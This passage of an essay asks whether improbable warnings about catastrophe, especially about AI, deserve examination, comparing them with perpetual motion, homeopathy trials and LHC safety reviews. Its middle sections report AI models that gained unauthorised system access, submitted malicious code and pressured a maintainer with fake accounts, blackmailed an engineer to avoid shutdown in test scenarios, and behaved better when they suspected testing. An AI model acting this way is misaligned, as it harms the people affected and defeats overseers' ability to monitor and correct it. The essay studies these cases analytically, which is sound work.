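| A defined quantity, entropy, which the engineer can calculate from heat and temperature | Expected utility, which is exact in simple choices, but nobody has a measure of how strongly an AI pursues outcomes |
| A boundary argument that holds whatever is inside the machine | An argument that inconsistent choosers lose money, whatever is inside them |
| A vast record of engines and other physical processes | Natural selection, human beings and a few years of capable AI |
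| Known scope conditions, such as a return to the starting state | "Powerful enough", without an agreed threshold |

The boundary argument is the best of these counterparts. Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap he prefers. If he starts with C, he pays to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C. He now has C again and is three dollars poorer. This would happen regardless of how his mind worked, just as the engineer's calculation holds for any arrangement of wheels.

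Under certain assumptions, a chooser that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, but the argument does not determine which one. An AI that cared most about doing what people asked could be consistent. To conclude that powerful AI will be dangerous, Yudkowsky has to add the empirical claim that today's training methods are unlikely to produce such preferences. Wentworth also knew of no good mathematical definition of what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism, and he noted that a system with plenty of resources could reach its goals without being very consistent.

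The scope condition is even vaguer. Yudkowsky thought that an AI as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he worried more about one at Einstein's level. He gave no test of how close a system was to the dangerous level.

Yudkowsky also does not think safe AI is impossible. He told Ngo that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build even a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. If conservation of energy is a constraint in Lange's sense, no future textbook will explain how to build a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky claims that people are not on course to find the right methods in time, and that they will get only one try with the most dangerous systems.

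Critics have sometimes read the perpetual motion comparison as a claim that alignment is impossible. Quintin Pope, a much more optimistic researcher, called it "completely ridiculous" to equate speculation about AI with the evidence for thermodynamics. When another critic made a similar complaint, Yudkowsky answered that he was asking what the plan was, not saying that alignment broke any such law. In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka compared alignment plans with plans for a nuclear reactor. This comparison fits better because an inspector can reject a reactor design that has no cooling system without believing that safe reactors are impossible.

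### Arguments that AI can never be safe

Some people claim that safe AI is impossible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said in 2024 that AI developers were promising a "perpetual safety device" for systems that would rewrite themselves indefinitely. *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay that opens with his remark, argues that a machine that keeps learning keeps changing, and that if only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe for humanity, it will sooner or later make an unsafe one. The essay accepts that engineers could add mechanisms to correct such changes, but argues that these would eventually fail.

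Whether alignment proposals would fail depends on how the risk of a machine becoming unsafe changes over time. If the risk is 1% every year, the machine has a 37% chance of staying safe for a century and less than a 1% chance for five centuries. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the machine has about a 98% chance of staying safe forever. So an argument for impossibility has to show that the risk cannot keep falling quickly. A commenter on the essay pointed out that humanity is a perpetual learning machine too, so the same reasoning would apply to us.

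Forrest Landry, who has worked on the subject for about fifteen years, claims that long-term safety is "100% impossible". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano read one of Landry's overview essays and declined to go further. Christiano said he would welcome a real impossibility proof, but that Landry alluded to limits on engineering without saying what they were. He added that the argument seemed to prove too much, since people can have children responsibly even though the long-term effects are hard to predict. He thought most scientists would regard the writing as crankery.

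A supporter of Landry's, who had spent months on the argument and tried to write seven summaries of it, replied that the same treatment would have led people to reject Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of mathematics. He also objected to the comparison with a child, because a child needs the same air, water and temperatures as its parents, while machines can run well in conditions that would kill people. He accused Christiano of a double standard, because nobody had demanded a proof when Christiano once wrote that it felt to him as though avoiding the worst failures should be possible.

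The reply about the child is fair, but it gives a reason to expect conflict between machines and people, not a proof that nobody could prevent it. The comparison with Gödel is weaker, because Gödel published his proof and other logicians could check each step. Christiano did roughly what Yudkowsky does with alignment proposals. He looked for the central step, did not find it and stopped reading. That was a reasonable use of his time, but it does not show that Landry's conclusion is false.

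### Good behaviour as a trend

Optimists sometimes dismiss Yudkowsky's argument in turn, on the grounds that AI models have so far mostly behaved well. The observation about their behavior is widely accepted. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would find it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person, and would probably pick Claude's, but he was still very worried about future models.

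A clean test record justifies only limited optimism. If a model shows no serious misbehaviour in 10,000 test conversations, then by the rule of three its rate of serious misbehaviour is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 300 failures daily. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that future models will resemble present ones. Yudkowsky denies the second assumption, so good behaviour by weaker models hardly bears on his argument.

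The record also has exceptions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is close to what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

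When the institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may therefore not carry over to situations they believe are real. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a related problem. Researchers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but recent models can solve harder problems without writing it down. If this continues, a model's record could look cleaner simply because people see less of its thinking.

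### How far alignment training generalizes

Yudkowsky's argument and the optimists' trend both depend on how a trained model behaves in situations unlike its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured this on existing models. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests. The tests used fictional scenarios in which an AI can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down.

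| Extra training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that give ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not make the model behave better on separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. The fix hid the problem from the people looking for it, which is what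 Yudkowsky says added complications do.

The advice data, by contrast, changed what the model did when it faced the dilemma itself, even though the data contained only conversations in which a person faced it. The model also did better on the broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

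These results count against rejecting alignment proposals without examining them. All the methods in the table train a model on examples of good conduct, and a critic with only a general argument would have had little reason to expect one to work so much better than another. Kutasov and colleagues had to test them to find out. Changing the training data made a large difference, whereas no change of design gets an engine past the Carnot limit.

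The results do not show that the difference would last in the much more capable systems that worry Yudkowsky. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes one reason it might not, which is central to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training might leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in familiar situations but lead to catastrophe in new ones. A model with such drives could have done well on all of Kutasov and colleagues' tests.

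Other work at Anthropic in 2026 also had mixed results. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved scores on all ten kinds of failure it tackled. Anthropic cautions that these scores are only a proxy for real behaviour, and that it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

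## Whether high stakes require examining improbable claims

People who think Yudkowsky is probably wrong about AI may still want someone to check his argument, because the loss would be enormous if he were right. The same reasoning could apply to any improbable claim if the possible benefit or harm is large enough. But checking has drawbacks, as doctors have found in a long dispute over clinical trials of homeopathy.

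### Testing homeopathy on patients

Homeopaths treat an illness with a substance that causes similar symptoms in healthy people, diluted many times. To make a remedy labelled 30C, they dilute the substance a hundredfold thirty times, or by a factor of 10⁶⁰ in total, and shake the mixture at each step, which they believe makes it stronger. If the starting solution contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules of the substance, the same volume of the finished remedy has roughly a 6 × 10⁻³⁷ chance of containing even one.

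In 2014 two American doctors, David Gorski and Steven Novella, argued that researchers should not test remedies like homeopathy on patients. Novella summarises their reasons in *Researching Magic* (2014). If homeopathy worked, large parts of chemistry and physics would have to be wrong, so a trial is very unlikely to find a useful treatment. It still takes up money, researchers' time and willing patients. Small early studies often produce false positives, which lead to larger studies, and settling the matter can take 10 to 20 years. Meanwhile, sellers can tell customers that scientists are studying the remedy.

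Chance alone produces many positive trials. Researchers usually call a result significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. Glasziou (2016), in *Still no evidence for homeopathy*, describes an Australian review he chaired, which drew on 176 trials. If no remedy worked, about nine of the trials (176 × 0.05) would still be significant, though some of those would favour the placebo. The chance of getting no significant results would be about 1 in 8,300. If researchers published all nine but only a fifth of the others, about 21% of the published trials would be significant.

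Something like this seems to have happened with trials of homeopathy. *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment* combined 54 trials and found signs that about eleven unfavourable trials were missing. Adjusting for the missing trials halved the average benefit, though it remained just statistically significant. The University of Marburg's *New publication about null effects* (2024) reports that a similar correction to another set of trials reduced the benefit to almost nothing. Yet *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, concludes that homeopathy does better than placebo.

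In *Plausibility and evidence* (2013), homeopathic physicians blame such disagreements on "plausibility bias". They argue that critics who cannot imagine how a remedy might work do not judge the trials fairly. In *Plausibility bias*, published in Science-Based Medicine, Gorski replies that he does have this bias and everyone should. He wants evidence for homeopathy, such as repeated cures of an incurable cancer, that is comparable in amount and quality to the evidence against it. He contrasts homeopathy with the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which surprised doctors but broke no law of physics.

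Bayes' theorem supports Gorski on the main point. Suppose a trial detects a working treatment 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 16. One positive trial raises the probability that an ordinary drug works from 20% to 80%, but it raises the probability for an improbable remedy from one in a million to only about 1 in 62,500. So a single new trial of such a remedy would hardly change a well-informed doctor's decision whatever the result, and a check that cannot change anyone's decision has very little value even when the stakes are high.

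The physicians are right that the objection from physics doesn't apply to every homeopathic remedy. Many are diluted lightly enough to still contain some of the original substance, and a critic needs ordinary medical grounds to dismiss those.

An essay in the Canadian magazine Policy Options argues for allowing some trials of homeopathy while accepting that it cannot work. Adding a remedy to patients' standard treatment costs almost nothing and puts them at virtually no risk, and a ban would let homeopaths complain that they aren't allowed to produce evidence. The author would require trials to be large and rigorous, and researchers to tell patients how poor the existing evidence is. This answers the objection about cost, but it is less clear that another trial would convince anyone. Glasziou reports that an international homeopathic organisation reacted to the Australian review by raising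 money to attack it rather than to pay for better research.

### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, and some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues counted the possible loss as at least 6.5 billion deaths, the world's population at the time. When the possible loss is that large, even a very small probability may be unacceptable. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examined safety studies for earlier plans to collide heavy nuclei. One study had put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁸, which still allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards.

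Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, considered four dangers:

- a bubble of more stable empty space that would spread and destroy everything;
- magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might break up ordinary matter;
- strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the Earth into more of the same;
- microscopic black holes that might swallow it.

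Their main argument was that the Earth has already survived natural collisions at least as energetic as the collider's. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have hit it more than 3 × 10²² times at such energies, which is equivalent to running the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times.

The comparison has a gap. A cosmic ray is moving fast when it hits something at rest, so any black hole it made might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore made their case in stages in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly, and Giddings and Mangano thought the arguments for this were very strong, but they went on to assume that the black holes were stable.

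In that case most of the black holes would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, with no visible harm. Giddings and Mangano then assumed that the black holes somehow lost their charge as well. Under that assumption, the danger depends on the distance below which hidden dimensions of space would make gravity unusually strong. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth within the Sun's lifetime. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. Giddings and Mangano also chose pessimistic assumptions throughout, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

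Ellis and colleagues also argued that the collisions are so hot that making a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A thousand collisions between heavy nuclei would be enough for a first test of this argument, so physicists could check it as soon as such collisions began.

If one argument in a series fails, the next can still hold, unless it fails for the same reason. The arguments about evaporation and charge depend on similar quantum principles. The argument from old stars doesn't, so it adds the most. Ord and colleagues still thought the case incomplete. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had a good basis for saying it was that low.

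Four of the five authors of the review worked at CERN, and one, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the black-hole paper the review relied on. They were well qualified, but Kent had recommended using experts with no stake in the experiment and agreeing on an acceptable risk in advance. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a critique of the earlier studies, suggests assigning someone to look for flaws. Its author notes that physicists usually drop a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being correct, and that this habit is unsafe when the planet could be destroyed.

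Examining the collider's safety was much easier to justify than testing homeopathy again. It took a few physicists' time, put nobody at risk, and could have changed the decision to switch on the machine.

### Predictions of catastrophe that failed

Many people think warnings about AI do not deserve examination, because predictions of catastrophe have always failed. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes fear of AI as a recent addition to older fears of overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war. He also recalls that experts predicted widespread computer failures for 1 January 2000, but few occurred.

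The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from a long-running podcast, and one of LeCun's premises was that whenever a new technology has created dangers, people have developed countermeasures. There are good historical examples: farmers raised food production faster than the population grew, programmers fixed the date error before 2000, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

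This is much better than a count of failures, and it also makes clearer when countermeasures work. They work when a danger grows slowly enough for people to respond, or when people can recover from the first disaster. Roman Yampolskiy replied on the same podcast that extinction would leave no second chance. LeCun also expects AI to improve gradually and defensive AI systems to block harmful ones, so his conclusion does not depend only on history. Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides in this debate disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about present facts.

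The countermeasures also depended on people taking warnings seriously. Programmers, for example, fixed the date error because others had warned them of the consequences. If everyone used the record as a reason to ignore warnings, they would remove one of the causes of the record, as lenders did when they relied on house prices never falling.

A short record of safety can be especially misleading when conditions change. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident, which shows with 95% confidence only that the risk per launch was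 below about 12%. None of those launches had taken place in such cold, so the managers, like Hume's Indian prince, were judging conditions outside their experience.

Testing the argument about AI requires deciding which predictions to count. Some involved no mechanism that science recognises, such as the preacher William Miller's prediction that Christ would return by 1844. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass famine relied on a recognised mechanism, but one that concerned crops and birth rates. Hardly any of the failed predictions concerned a machine that might pursue its own goals against people's wishes. The closest comparison to an intelligence explosion may be the wartime fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, since both involve a process that feeds itself. Physicists rejected that fear by calculating that the fire would lose energy faster than it gained it, not by citing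 earlier false alarms.

Many failed predictions can still leave a large risk. If a hundred predictions of extinction had failed and AI were simply the next case, Laplace's rule of succession would give the AI prediction a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 80 million expected deaths. The reliability of this estimate depends on the reference class, but someone who relies on the count of failed predictions cannot use it to show that the warning is negligible.

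### Only survivors can look back

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would have survived to record it. Anyone alive to check would therefore find that all such predictions had failed, however dangerous the past had been. Some predictions of smaller disasters have come true, since people warned of pandemics before Covid-19.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that observers tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. In an invented example, huge asteroids strike 50 out of 100 inhabited planets, and intelligent life survives on only five of the 50. That leaves 55 planets with observers, of which five, or 9%, show signs of a strike, although the true rate was 50%.

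Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that this effect does not distort. If natural catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before their region was hit. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. They added that the limit does not generally cover dangers that only new technology makes possible, such as engineered microbes.

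Researchers disagree about how much survivor selection matters. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every member misses. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By similar reasoning, humanity's long survival is some evidence that natural risks are low. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used our species' 200,000-year survival to estimate that the annual risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 14,000, and judged that selection had probably not distorted the result much.

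The dispute makes little difference to warnings about AI. Most of the failed predictions concerned famines, pollution or computer faults, which would have left many survivors, so selection does not explain why they failed. The 200,000 years that humans lived without capable machines also provide little evidence about what such machines would do.

### Pascal's mugging

Price's advice is "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Taken alone, this rule is easy to exploit. In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. He called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God. If the victim gives the threat 1 chance in 10²⁰ of being real and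 the stranger names 10³⁰ people, the expected loss is ten billion lives. If the victim still refuses, the stranger can name a larger number.

One reply is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, but small risks add up. A regulator who ignored every risk below one in a million could allow 10,000 experiments at half that risk, which together would have about a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. Robin Hanson suggested instead that the probability assigned to a threat should fall as the number of people threatened rises. At most about one person in N can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so a threat against N people would start with a probability of at most about 1/N. The expected loss then stays at or below about one life, whatever number the stranger names. This stops the mugging, but it would also require someone who really held such a position to ignore very strong evidence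 of it.

Price thinks the objection is reasonable but does not apply to AI, because leading researchers give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. Those figures are judgements, and other leading researchers reject them. Still, one can test whether a warning depends on the size of the loss by imagining a smaller one. A 1% chance of an accident that killed a million people would mean 10,000 expected deaths and would clearly deserve study. The stranger's threat would not deserve study if it were against a million people and had a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. A warning about AI is more like the mugging if it relies on trillions of future lives to make up for a minute probability.

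### Cheap first checks

An inexpensive first check can sort improbable claims before a full study. In an invented example, one of 1,000 warnings is real. A full study costs $100,000 and always gives the right answer, while a first check costs $1,000. A strict check passes 90% of real warnings and 5% of false ones, and a lenient check passes 99% of real warnings and 20% of false ones.

| Policy | Total cost | Chance of missing the real warning |
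|---|---|---|
| Strict check, then full study of those that pass | $6.1 million | 10% |
| Lenient check, then full study of those that pass | $21.1 million | 1% |
| Full study of every warning | $100 million | 0% |

The strict check is the best of the three options if catching the real warning is worth less than about $170 million. The lenient check is best between that and about $7.9 billion, and studying every claim is best above that. So higher stakes justify examining less probable claims. But if people learn that any alarming claim gets a full study, they may produce a million such claims, and studying them all would cost $100 billion.

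One good first check, proposed by Ernst (2026) in *Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence*, is to require a clear explanation of how a treatment could work, consistent with established science, before anyone tests it on patients. This would prevent many pointless trials, though the heart drugs that killed patients in the 1980s would have passed it. A laboratory test can be more informative. In 1988 the immunologist Jacques Benveniste reported in *Nature* that an antibody solution still affected blood cells after he had diluted it until no antibody molecules should have remained. The journal's editor and two colleagues visited his laboratory for about a week. When they concealed which tubes had contained the antibody, the effect disappeared.

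It is reasonable to demand a working demonstration, as the Patent Office did in 1911, from an inventor who promises a benefit, but not from someone who warns of extinction, because the demonstration would be the disaster. They can still demonstrate one step of the mechanism. At a hearing after the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman clamped a piece of the seal's rubber, put it in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back. For AI, researchers can test whether a model deceives its operators or breaks rules to finish a task. Some models have done these things, which is enough to justify further study, although it does not show that a more capable model would cause a catastrophe.

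People can also limit the burden an untested claim can impose on others. A homeopath who wants a trial can reasonably ask for volunteers who know the evidence, but can't reasonably ask patients to give up an effective drug. Google's $10 million re-examination of cold fusion was easy to accept because the company paid for it and exposed nobody to a serious new risk. Someone who warns about AI can fairly ask experts to spend a day on the argument. To ask a government to halt an industry, they would also need to show that the halt would reduce the danger enough to justify the harm it would cause.

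The same limit applies to a company that says its AI is safe, because other people bear the risk if the company is wrong. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure. A company could not test for extinction that way, so it would have to explain why its system is safe and let outsiders look for flaws, as physicists did with the collider.
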